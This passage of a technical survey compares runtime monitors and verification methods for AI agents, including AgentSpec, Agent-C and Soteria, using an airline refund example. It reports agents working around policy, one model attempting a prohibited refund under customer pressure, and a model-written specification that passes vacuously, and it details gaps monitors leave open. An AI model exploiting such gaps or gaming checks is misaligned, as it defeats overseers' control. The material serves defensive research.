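| Edit automaton | drop and add calls | replaces the refund with a request for approval |

Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties. Many of these are *renewal properties*, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The notice rule is an example, because a run obeys it if it keeps returning to a point where no notice is outstanding. In theory, the monitor could hold back the refund until the agent proposes the notice, then release both together. This wouldn't work well for the airline, because the agent needs the result of the refund to write an accurate notice.

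Inserting the notice is more practical. The airline's software could send a standard message after every refund without waiting for the agent. Compliance with the rule would then depend on the mail service instead of the language model.

Editing has its own drawbacks. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* cites a proof that edit automata with finite memory can enforce only some of the properties that a finite automaton can describe. It also notes that monitors compose for safety properties but not in general. The airline can therefore have one blocking monitor for each safety rule, as long as each monitor records a call only after all of them have permitted it. Monitors that insert calls can conflict; for example, one might send a notice after every refund while another forbids messages to a customer who has opted out.

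### True, false and not yet known

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed three verdicts for a monitor: *true*, *false* and *not yet known*. The first two are permanent, and the third combines De Giacomo and colleagues' "satisfied for now" and "violated for now". The refund cap can become false but never true while the run continues, because the agent can always propose another refund. The notice rule stays "not yet known" throughout the run.

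A monitor that blocks only calls that would make a rule false will never act on the notice rule. To act when the agent tries to finish, the monitor must distinguish between the two "for now" verdicts. If a notice is outstanding, the rule is violated for now, and the monitor can refuse to close the task.

That refusal doesn't make the agent send the notice. The agent may repeat the same lookup until it runs out of time, or its process may crash. But the airline will have an open task instead of one wrongly marked complete, so an employee can contact the customer.

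### AgentSpec's rules

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for runtime rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed refund, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of true-or-false conditions, which can be Python functions of the user's request and the trace. If all the conditions are true, the system enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking a person, having the language model reconsider, or carrying out a predefined action.

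The airline's second rule fits this format. The trigger is a refund, the check is "amount > 500 and no approval yet", and the enforcement is to ask a person. A rule triggered by the end of the task could have a predefined action that sends a notice the agent left out, so AgentSpec is an editing monitor in Ligatti's sense. Stopping the agent as an enforcement reliably prevents the call, but asking the model to reconsider may not.

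Wang and his co-authors tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the relevant fault. The paper's abstract reports over 90%. Coverage was uneven, with the rules flagging only 3 of the 25 programs in the side-channel leak category.

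In household robot tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented all eight traffic violations in a driving test. The researchers wrote these rules for the kinds of risk in each test, so the results show that the mechanism works for anticipated dangers.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code but prevented only five of the eight traffic violations. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including pouring water onto a houseplant. Checking the rules took only a few milliseconds.

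### Agent-C's solver

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks each call while the language model is generating it. In its rule language, the airline's cancellation rule would look roughly like this:

Before(cancel(rid = r), True, flown_check(rid = q), q = r and output = "not flown")

When the model completes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. If so, the call goes ahead. If Z3 finds none, or doesn't reach an answer, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can go back to the beginning of the call. Commercial providers don't give access to all the necessary token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt. After a limited number of failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error message as the next call.

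Agent-C permits an action if the verdict is "true" or "not yet known". It also checks all the rules together, which can reveal conflicts early. Suppose the agent has recorded that a customer opted out of all messages, and the rules forbid any message after that. Paying a refund would not immediately break this rule or the notice rule, but no continuation could satisfy both, so Agent-C would reject the refund. A monitor that checked the rules one at a time would permit it, and the agent would then be unable to finish without breaking one.

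Rules can also use read-only functions to look up data behind the tools. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. Agent-C blocked it with a rule that compares the chosen payment method with the original one. Refunds may also go to an existing gift card, but the printed formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so a refund to somebody else's gift card would go through unless the refund tool itself rejected it.

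The airline could express its refund cap with a function that reads the running total. The assumption about other processes matters here, because two Agent-C agents could each read $400 and each permit another $400.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns. Here, a trace complies if some continuation of it satisfies the rules, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a required notice is sent. When the model stops calling tools, Agent-C checks whether the trace may end there. If a notice is outstanding, the session ends with an error status. A second theorem covers only sessions that end without an error status.

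The tests used 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with three trials of each. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule:

| Model | Shop, no monitor | Airline, no monitor | Both, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 100% |

The difference was larger when simulated customers tried to make the agent break the rules. Without a monitor, Sonnet broke a rule in 13 of 17 such shop tasks and did the intended damage in five. With Agent-C, it did neither in any task. The checks made runs slower. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task instead of 333.

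### Soteria's monitor

Soteria's monitor uses the same first-order formulas as its plan verifier, but it doesn't need a solver because the trace contains concrete values. It can evaluate each formula by going through the recorded calls. Before a call runs, the monitor adds it to the trace without a result, evaluates the relevant safety rules, and blocks the call if it violates any of them. After a permitted call, the monitor adds the result and checks any rules that depend on it, but by then it is too late to prevent the call. It checks obligations such as the notice only when the task ends.

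He and colleagues found no violations when they tested Soteria on 207 tasks with each of four models. On the 50 airline tasks, with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. With the monitor, both committed none. Verified plans alone didn't prevent violations because Soteria sometimes proceeds with a partly verified plan, and the agent can depart from any plan.

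The three systems differ mainly in when they check a call and what they do about a violation:

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Soteria's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | before a call, after a result and at the end of the task | while the model generates a call | before a call, after its result and at the end of the task |
| Method | Python functions | solver | evaluation of formulas on the trace |
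| Response to a violation | stop, ask a person, reconsider or act | discard the call and generate another | block the call and return the reason |
| Notice outstanding at the end | a rule can send it | session ends with an error status | final check fails |

Agent-C and Soteria each block calls that break their formulas, and the researchers then count how often the agent broke the rules those formulas express. The resulting scores of 100% show that the software works as designed, but not that the formulas capture the company's policy. He et al. report that they corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results.

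One example from He et al. shows how a formula can fail to enforce a policy. An agent without a monitor upgraded a reservation to business class because business tickets qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their cancellation formula requires only that an earlier lookup showed a business ticket, or that another ground for cancellation applies. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and checked that it was unflown, the formula would have accepted the cancellation.

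AgentSpec's low compliance scores in these comparisons may be due more to how the rules were translated than to AgentSpec itself. Kamath and colleagues measured compliance of 84% on shop tasks and 79% on airline tasks for AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B, and He and colleagues measured between 62% and 86% on airline tasks, depending on the model. Each team was comparing AgentSpec with its own system and translated the rules into AgentSpec's format. AgentSpec's conditions can be Python functions of the whole trace, so they should be able to express a rule such as "check before cancelling".

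All three monitors apply fixed rules to recorded facts. Some newer monitors instead use past runs to estimate the probability of a future violation, so their guarantees are statistical.

### Proving facts about a policy and enforcing it

Many companies already have access policies, which specify who may do what, and a solver can prove facts about them. For example, if the airline's policy lets service agents refund up to $500 and supervisors refund any amount, a solver can prove that no combination of clauses lets a service agent refund $501.

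This proof covers only the text of the policy. To enforce the policy, a program has to intercept each refund, identify who is making it, and block it if the policy doesn't allow it. If the airline runs its AI agent under a supervisor's account, or the refund tool never checks the policy, the proof remains valid but the agent can still refund $5,000. Access policies also often apply to each request separately, so an agent could get around this one by splitting a large refund, as it could with the airline's second rule.

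### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney prove that the enforcing program is correct, using PocketFlow, a small framework that runs an agent's workflow graph. Their proof represents the language model as a procedure with no body, so the Dafny verifier must account for any action the model could return. The approach is called *containment verification* because it verifies the software around the model rather than the model itself.

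PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The framework rejects any other proposed action, so that action has no effect outside the framework.

The proof uses two state machines. An abstract machine describes safe behavior, and a detailed machine models the loop in which PocketFlow receives and carries out actions. Dafny checks four claims:

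- The abstract machine obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- The two machines start in matching states.
- Whenever the detailed machine takes a step from a matching state, the abstract machine can take a matching step for the same action, and their states still match afterwards.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

By induction, every run of the detailed machine has a matching abstract run. The abstract run is safe, so the detailed run is safe too. The argument for the refund cap has the same structure, but Dafny also verifies that the model of the program performs the check.

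Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two workflows. Dafny confirmed each path through the workflows in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny rejects wrong proofs, but a specification that checks nothing can still mislead the user. To reduce this risk, the researchers normally hid the program from the model that wrote the safety property. When they let it see the program for comparison, it left a field in one specification unfilled, so the safety condition was true only because there was nothing to check. That specification still passed all the automatic quality checks. An airline would make the same mistake if it proved that every recorded refund stays within the cap but never recorded any refunds.

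The guarantee for the deployed agent depends on *effect exclusivity*, a form of complete mediation in which every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and the model of the program represents it as an event. The proof assumes this condition but does not establish it. The proof does not cover direct network access, faults in Python or flaws in the operating system. It also does not cover concurrency, so a verified framework could still pay out $1,200 on the $800 ticket. The proof applies to the state machine, not the running Python program, which the researchers checked with ordinary tests.

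The design of the interface largely determines how much the guarantee is worth. If one permitted action is "run any shell command", the framework can control whether the agent runs a command but not what the command does. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces, with a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from anything that bypasses them.

They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is right for actions that pass through the interface, because the proof covers every action a model could choose. It is less convincing for effect exclusivity, because a flaw such as Copy Fail can do no harm for years while nobody has found it, and a more capable model is more likely to find it.

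## When the agent departs from the checked plan or an action is blocked

A proof that a plan is safe covers only runs that follow the plan. Suppose the airline has verified a plan that checks the flown status of R7, cancels it and then asks an employee about the $620 refund. A language model still issues the calls, and the proof doesn't stop it from cancelling R7 before checking the status. A monitor can block the early cancellation, but then the agent needs another way to finish the task, and many agents don't find one.

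### Following the plan, using it as a guide, or writing a new one

Under the strictest remedy, the software that runs the tools tracks the agent's current state in the plan and permits a call only if an edge from that state allows it and the edge's guard is true. Every run then follows the plan, so any safety property of the plan also holds for the run. The software has to check each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Otherwise, an agent whose plan contains "cancel R7" could cancel R8 instead.

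Soteria has a strict mode of this kind, which accepts only fully verified plans. In an example from He and colleagues, the agent looks up a reservation and then tries to cancel it. The plan permits only a check of whether the flight has already been flown at that point, so Soteria blocks the cancellation and returns the list of permitted actions. The agent then makes the check and continues. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that contract. If a call fails, for example because of a network timeout, the agent stays in the same state and can try again. Retrying a refund this way could pay it twice.

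The strict mode also blocks harmless calls. If the customer writes "cancel R7 and also look up R8", but the plan has no edge for the second lookup, the agent can't look up R8.

Soteria's other mode, which the team used in its experiments, shows the agent the plan as a flowchart and lets it choose the tools. The flowchart shrinks as results arrive. For example, if the customer booked 26 hours ago, the branch for bookings under 24 hours disappears. The lookup of R8 goes through because it breaks no rule. In this mode, safety depends on the monitor, which checks every call, and the plan mainly helps the agent finish. After a blocked call, the agent receives the reason and can look for another branch among the remaining steps. If there is none, it has to rely on its own reasoning.

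A system can also write and verify a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. Soteria does this at every turn of a conversation, because the customer's next message may change the task. The check on the new plan must account for actions already taken. Suppose a customer paid $800 and the old plan has already refunded $400. A new plan that refunds up to $800 would pass a check that starts from zero, although total refunds could reach $1,200.

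In Soteria's published encoding, the log of calls starts empty for each plan. This makes the cancellation rule stricter than necessary, because a new plan must repeat the flown check even if the agent has just made it. The empty log can also let the agent break another rule in the study, which says that an agent that has looked up a reservation must check the flown status before transferring the customer to an employee. If the lookup happened in the previous turn, without a flown check, and the new plan only transfers the customer, the plan passes because its log contains no lookup. The monitor keeps the whole trace and would block the transfer. A verifier could avoid both problems by starting each plan's log with the calls already made.

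### Graphs that change during a run

The checks in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* rely on a graph that stays as the developer wired it. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) surveys many systems without such a graph, and sorts them by when and how they settle the structure. Each option calls for a different check:

| Structure of the workflow | Example | When to check |
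|---|---|---|
| fixed before deployment | "if retrieval fails, retry once" | once |
| selected from a larger graph | an easy question skips some steps | once for order, each time for dead ends |
| generated for each task | a new graph for each customer request | before each run |
| edited during the run | a new agent joins after a failure | after each edit |

Selecting part of a checked graph by removing edges can't create a new path. If no path in the full graph cancels a booking before checking whether the flight has been flown, no path in the smaller graph does either. But removing the edge from refund to notify would leave the agent stuck after the refund. If the software skips a step by connecting the steps before and after it, it adds an edge. Skipping "ask a human" this way creates the bypass that a gate coverage check is meant to detect.

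Editing the graph during a run is harder because each edit requires a new check. Xavier and colleagues propose forbidding edits altogether as an alternative. A new check must start from the agent's current position and history. Suppose the agent is about to cancel R7 when an edit inserts a flown check earlier in the graph. A search from the entry would find a flown check on every path to the cancellation and pass the graph, even though the agent has already gone past the inserted check without running it. The software must also hold back further calls until it finishes checking the edited graph. The systems in the survey that edit running graphs mostly accept changes based on feedback from the run or a task score, neither of which establishes that the new graph obeys a rule.

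### Safe success rate

An agent that refuses every request breaks few rules but helps nobody. Researchers therefore combine completion and compliance in one measure. The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule:

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Here n is the number of tasks, Rᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the trace for task i contains at least one violation and 0 otherwise. If an airline agent completes 60 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks a rule in 15 of those 60, its safe success rate is 45%. Those 15 tasks are *unsafe successes*. A refusal counts as a success if the policy required it.

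Dantas and colleagues define the same measure but apply the rules to the plan, which works because their plans have no branches. When a plan has branches and the agent may abandon it, the score has to be computed from the trace.

The measure doesn't reflect how bad a violation is. An unapproved refund of $5,000 counts the same as one of $501, and a failed task counts as zero whether the agent did nothing or cancelled the wrong reservation. The measure also depends on who wrote the scoring rules, which matters a great deal in the two main experiments.

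### Soteria's results

The 207 tasks in He and colleagues' evaluation of Soteria come from three benchmarks. Two of these, with 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, come from τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers and mainly compares the final database with the expected one. The other 43 tasks come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long procedures such as editing documents and managing files. Each of four language models attempted every task once with Soteria and once with each of four baselines:

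- no protection except the policy in the model's instructions
- NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software, with a language model judging each call
- AgentSpec
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, another runtime monitor.

The table gives the best baseline result for each model, first for all completed tasks and then for tasks completed without a violation. These two figures can come from different baselines. Soteria has only one column because its runs had no violations.

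| Benchmark | Model | Best baseline, all completed | Best baseline, safe success | Soteria, safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Shop | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
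| Shop | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Shop | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria has the highest safe success rate in every row, but the scoring uses the formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, including those the team corrected during its audit. A baseline can therefore lose points for breaking a formula that Soteria's design prevents it from breaking. The column for all completed tasks is a fairer comparison because it counts completions using the benchmarks' own evaluators. On that measure, Soteria still leads clearly with both Claude models on the airline and shop tasks, but with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks it only ties.

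With Soteria, Opus gained 44 percentage points on the shop tasks over the unprotected agent, about 37 from completing more tasks and the other seven from avoiding violations. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information for an exchange or a return and then handed the customer to an employee. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that named the change and its arguments, it made the change every time.

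Soteria is weakest on Toolathlon, where it completed four of the 43 tasks with Haiku and eight with Opus. The unprotected agents completed seven and 13, respectively, but many of those completions broke a rule, such as the requirement to read a file back after writing it. A company that cares about those rules would still prefer Soteria, but every model completed less than a fifth of the tasks with it.

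On the airline and shop tasks, Soteria cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much per task as an unprotected agent, largely because it writes a new plan at every turn. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it, or about $0.90 and $0.61 per safe success. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper than the unprotected agent for all four models.

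Most of these figures come from a single run. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 60%, chance can move the result by about 14 points either way. That leaves little doubt about the 32-point lead with Opus on the airline tasks, but the 10-point lead with GPT-5.4-mini is less certain. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

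### What verification added

The team also built Soteria up one component at a time on the airline tasks. The first row of this table comes from the main comparison and has no plan at all:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
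| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan cut violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini. Differences this small may be due to chance, since the unprotected GPT-5.4-mini agent's violations had a standard deviation of 4.2 across the five repeated runs. The agent is also free to ignore the plan, so one would expect a weak effect. The proof would apply directly in strict mode, but He and colleagues report no results for that mode.

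The monitor brought violations to zero without reducing the number of completed tasks. With Gemini, the agent completed 62% of the tasks with or without the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, completions rose from 54% to 60% with the monitor. Blocking a call therefore didn't make these agents get stuck more often, at least when they had a plan to return to.

The experiment didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it can't show how much the proof contributes to the final success rates. That combination would also have had no violations of the monitor's formulas. A verified plan may guide the agent better after a blocked call, but the data would look the same if any reasonable plan helped as much.

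### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bleaker result on similar tasks. The study tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs.

In the simplest set-up, the model called the tools directly. In the other two, the same model also acted as planner and verifier, with separate instructions for each role. The verifier had only general instructions in one of these set-ups, and also had the company's rules in the other. When the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting those as failures would have changed one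 outcome.

A script then searched each trace for three kinds of violation: changing data before confirming the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit consent, and using made-up data. The study reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues attribute this result to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes, and they point out that nobody has replicated it.

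Blocked agents did try other routes, but the results without a verifier make this an incomplete explanation:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
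| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% when nothing blocked the agents, so the verifier can't have caused the low rates. It raised them slightly in three of the four rows. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded almost as often as runs with neither problem (18.7% compared with 21.3%, including unsafe successes). The verifier's clearest drawback was extra computation, since the set-ups that included it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

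The 94% also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where nearly every completed task still contained a violation. The verifier and the audit probably applied different standards. The verifier's published instructions require it to approve every search for a customer's identity, whereas the audit counts a search with made-up details as a violation. Made-up identifiers were by far this model's most common violation in the shop, so the verifier could catch nearly everything its instructions prohibit and still miss them.

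Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the language model's judgment with a program that checks every identifier against the results of earlier calls. Soteria's airline rules already include such checks. For example, an agent can cancel only a reservation it has looked up.

A rejection can lead the agent to correct its mistake. In one airline run, the agent proposed to change a customer's flights without confirming who the customer was. The verifier rejected the call and named the missing step. The agent then asked for the customer's details, confirmed them and completed the task.

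### Why the two results differ

The models are an obvious difference. The small models completed at most 28.7% of any set of tasks, with or without a verifier, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks without protection. An agent's safe success rate can't exceed its overall success rate, so even a perfect monitor could not have brought the small models close to Soteria's results unless it also made them better at the tasks. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover differently.

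Differences in guidance may matter too. Agents in both studies received a reason when a call was blocked. The agents with a verifier in the τ-bench study also had a planner, but it only suggested the next step in ordinary language, while Soteria's agents could see all the remaining branches, usually from a plan that had passed verification.

The studies also measured safety differently. Soteria's trace contains only tool calls, so its formulas can't express the rule that a customer must explicitly agree to a change. An agent could therefore get a perfect score in Soteria's evaluation despite canceling a reservation without asking the customer to confirm, which the audit in the τ-bench study would count as a violation. Some of the violations reported in the audit may be mistakes, because the τ-bench study cross-checked its labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test. The two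 studies' results can't be compared directly until somebody scores both sets of traces by the same rules.

A better experiment would run small and large models on the same tasks, with the same monitor, and vary only the help an agent gets after a blocked call: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, an unverified plan, or a verified plan. Comparing the last two would show what the proof adds to the plan. Agent-C would also be a useful comparison because, like Soteria, it blocks every call that breaks its formulas, but it has no plan. It was not among Soteria's baselines. Each condition would need several runs, and people who did not help write the formulas should judge the traces, including what the customer agreed to.

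## What property-based tests show, and where they fall short of proof

The experiments with Soteria and with the τ-bench verifier ran agents on fixed lists of at most about 200 tasks. In property-based testing, a developer can run many more cases by writing one program that generates them and another that checks whether each run obeyed a rule. Even a long series of passes covers only a sample of the possible cases, so the developer needs statistics to work out how much it establishes.

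### Generators, properties and shrinking

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes a *property*, a function that should return "true" for every input, and a *generator*, which produces random inputs. An ordinary test, by contrast, checks one input against one expected result. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default and prints the first one that makes the property false. For example, reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the opposite order. If the programmer forgets to switch the order, QuickCheck can find the mistake in a single test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

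A poor generator can make a series of passes almost worthless. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. They generated arbitrary lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Very short lists are often sorted by chance, so only 19 of 100 passing tests in one series used a list with more than one element. A faulty function could work on the short lists and fail on longer ones. They solved the problem with a generator that builds only sorted lists. In a larger program, every property passed, but more than 95% of the relevant test cases were easy. Claessen and Hughes warn of a "false sense of security" and call the lack of any coverage measure QuickCheck's major limitation.

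Randomly generated inputs can be large, which makes a failure hard to understand. *Shrinking* replaces a failing input with a smaller one that still fails. The original QuickCheck didn't do this, but one of its users, Andy Gill, added a function that lists smaller variants of an input for the tool to try.

QuickCheck worked best on functions without side effects. An agent's tools change databases, so the result of one call depends on earlier calls, and a test has to generate whole sequences. IOHK's *An in-depth look at quickcheck-state-machine* (2019), an engineering guide, gives the example of a database where a program must create a table before adding rows to it. The generator has to respect such dependencies, and so does shrinking, because removing the call that creates the table would make the rest of the sequence meaningless. Hackage's *quickcheck-state-machine* page describes a Haskell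 library in which the tester specifies correct behaviour as a state machine with a precondition and a postcondition for each call. A static checker uses the same contracts, but the test compares them with the real program's behaviour.

### A test for the refund cap

The airline's fourth rule, the cap on refunds, suits this kind of test. Each test case describes a customer and the behaviour of the simulated tools:

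| Part of the test case | Values the generator can choose |
|---|---|
| Amount paid | $0 to $3,000, with extra weight on $0, $1, $500 and $501 |
| Customer's requests | one to ten, such as a refund, the same refund again or a question about the booking |
| Tool results | flown or not flown; the employee approves or refuses |
| Tool failures | none, an error before payment, or a payment that goes through without a reply |

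The property is that after every call, the payment simulator has paid out no more than the customer paid. The test must read the payout total from the simulator, because the monitor's record may be wrong.

Suppose the monitor adds a refund to its total only after the payment service confirms it. The first failing case might have a $1,340 ticket, seven requests and two tool failures. Shrinking removes requests and lowers amounts as long as the test still fails, and could end with a customer who paid $1 and asks for it back. The service pays the dollar, its reply gets lost, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $2. A developer can see the cause almost immediately in this smaller case.

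Shrinking is less reliable when a language model chooses the calls. If the agent retries the payment only one time in five, a single run of the smaller case passes 80% of the time, and the tool then wrongly discards that case. Running each smaller case 14 times gives a 96% chance of at least one failure.

The developer should also count how many runs include an attempt to exceed the cap. If the customer has already flown, or the agent pays one modest refund, the run passes without testing much. If only 100 of 1,000 runs include such an attempt, the other 900 passes provide almost no evidence about whether the cap holds when the agent tries to exceed it.

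### Faults that need two requests at once

The generator above issues requests one at a time, so it can't find the concurrent-refund fault, which occurs only when two requests read the total before either updates it. Running more tests with this generator doesn't help, because each run has zero probability of triggering the fault.

To find it, the generator has to start some requests in parallel. The order of parallel calls is unpredictable, so the test also needs a different way to judge the result. It can check whether running the requests one at a time, in some order, would have given the same result. If two requests for $400 arrive when only $400 is left to refund, whichever goes first should succeed and the other should fail. If both succeed, the result matches neither order, so the test reports a fault.

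Whether a test triggers the fault still depends on timing. If the requests start at random moments within the same second, and the fault needs them to start within five milliseconds of each other, about 1% of runs will trigger it. *Finding Race Conditions in Erlang with QuickCheck and PULSE* (Claessen, Palka and colleagues, 2009) points out that traditional unit tests normally miss such faults because the faults depend so much on timing.

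Parallel tests have found faults of this kind in widely used software. Klarna, which handles invoices for web shops, had seen file errors every other month for a year and couldn't trace them. The errors came from the storage layer of Mnesia, a database for the language Erlang. In *How I found five lurking race conditions in mnesia with 200 lines*, Hughes reports finding five such faults with 200 lines of QuickCheck code.

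### How much a series of passes establishes

Suppose a fault shows up in each run with probability p. One run passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default, which gives it a 9.5% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Running 1,000 tests raises the chance to 63%. The next table shows how many runs it takes to reach 95%. The last column assumes $0.32 per run, which is what an airline task cost with an unprotected Claude Opus 4.6 in the Soteria experiments.

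| Probability of the fault per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Cost at $0.32 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $960 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $9,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about $960,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion | about $960 million |

The same formula gives an upper bound when every test passes. After 1,000 passes, we look for the failure rate at which such a series would have only a 5% chance:

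(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But if the airline's agent handles a million conversations a day, the test results are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures a day. By contrast, the invariance proof for the refund cap rules out every failure if its assumptions hold.

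*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents, applies similar statistics to repeated runs of the same scenario and calculates a confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate, "fail" if it lies entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the paper's worked example, the agent has 50 trials and needs a pass rate of 85%. The interval starts at 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the airline required a pass rate of 99.9% for its refund cap, even 1,000 passes without a failure would be inconclusive under AgentAssay's formula. A "pass" verdict would take 3,838 passes without a failure. This is more than 2,995 mainly because the permitted 5% error is split between the interval's upper and lower limits.

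If a developer responds to an inconclusive verdict by adding runs until it changes to "pass", a bad agent gets several chances to pass, and the error rate can exceed 5%. To avoid this, the developer has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

### The premises behind the bound

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, inputs follow the same distribution in testing and in use, the agent doesn't change, and the test classifies each run correctly.

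Runs are often not independent because testers reuse scenarios. Suppose the airline's 1,000 runs repeat 50 customer stories 20 times each. For a fault that depends on the story, the airline has tested only 50 cases, and the upper bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

Testers can match the distribution when they have past data. Claessen and Hughes note that commercial tools for random testing are meant to match the data a system will receive in use, so that testers can estimate the time between failures. The airline could likewise draw its test cases from old conversations.

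The 0.3% bound holds for the customers in the test, but not for an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose one message in a million contains wording that makes the agent pay a refund twice. A thousand tests will almost certainly miss it, and in ordinary use it causes about one failure a day. An attacker who discovers the wording can cause the failure in every conversation they start. Adding known attacks to the generator shows how the agent handles those attacks, but the attacker can look for another. Attackers can also exploit the agent's randomness by repeating a request. If the agent fails 0.3% of the time on a given request, somebody who tries it in 1,000 chats has a 95% chance of at least one failure.

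The bound also applies only to the version of the agent the airline tested. If the provider updates the model or a developer edits the agent's instructions, the earlier passes don't establish a bound for the new version.

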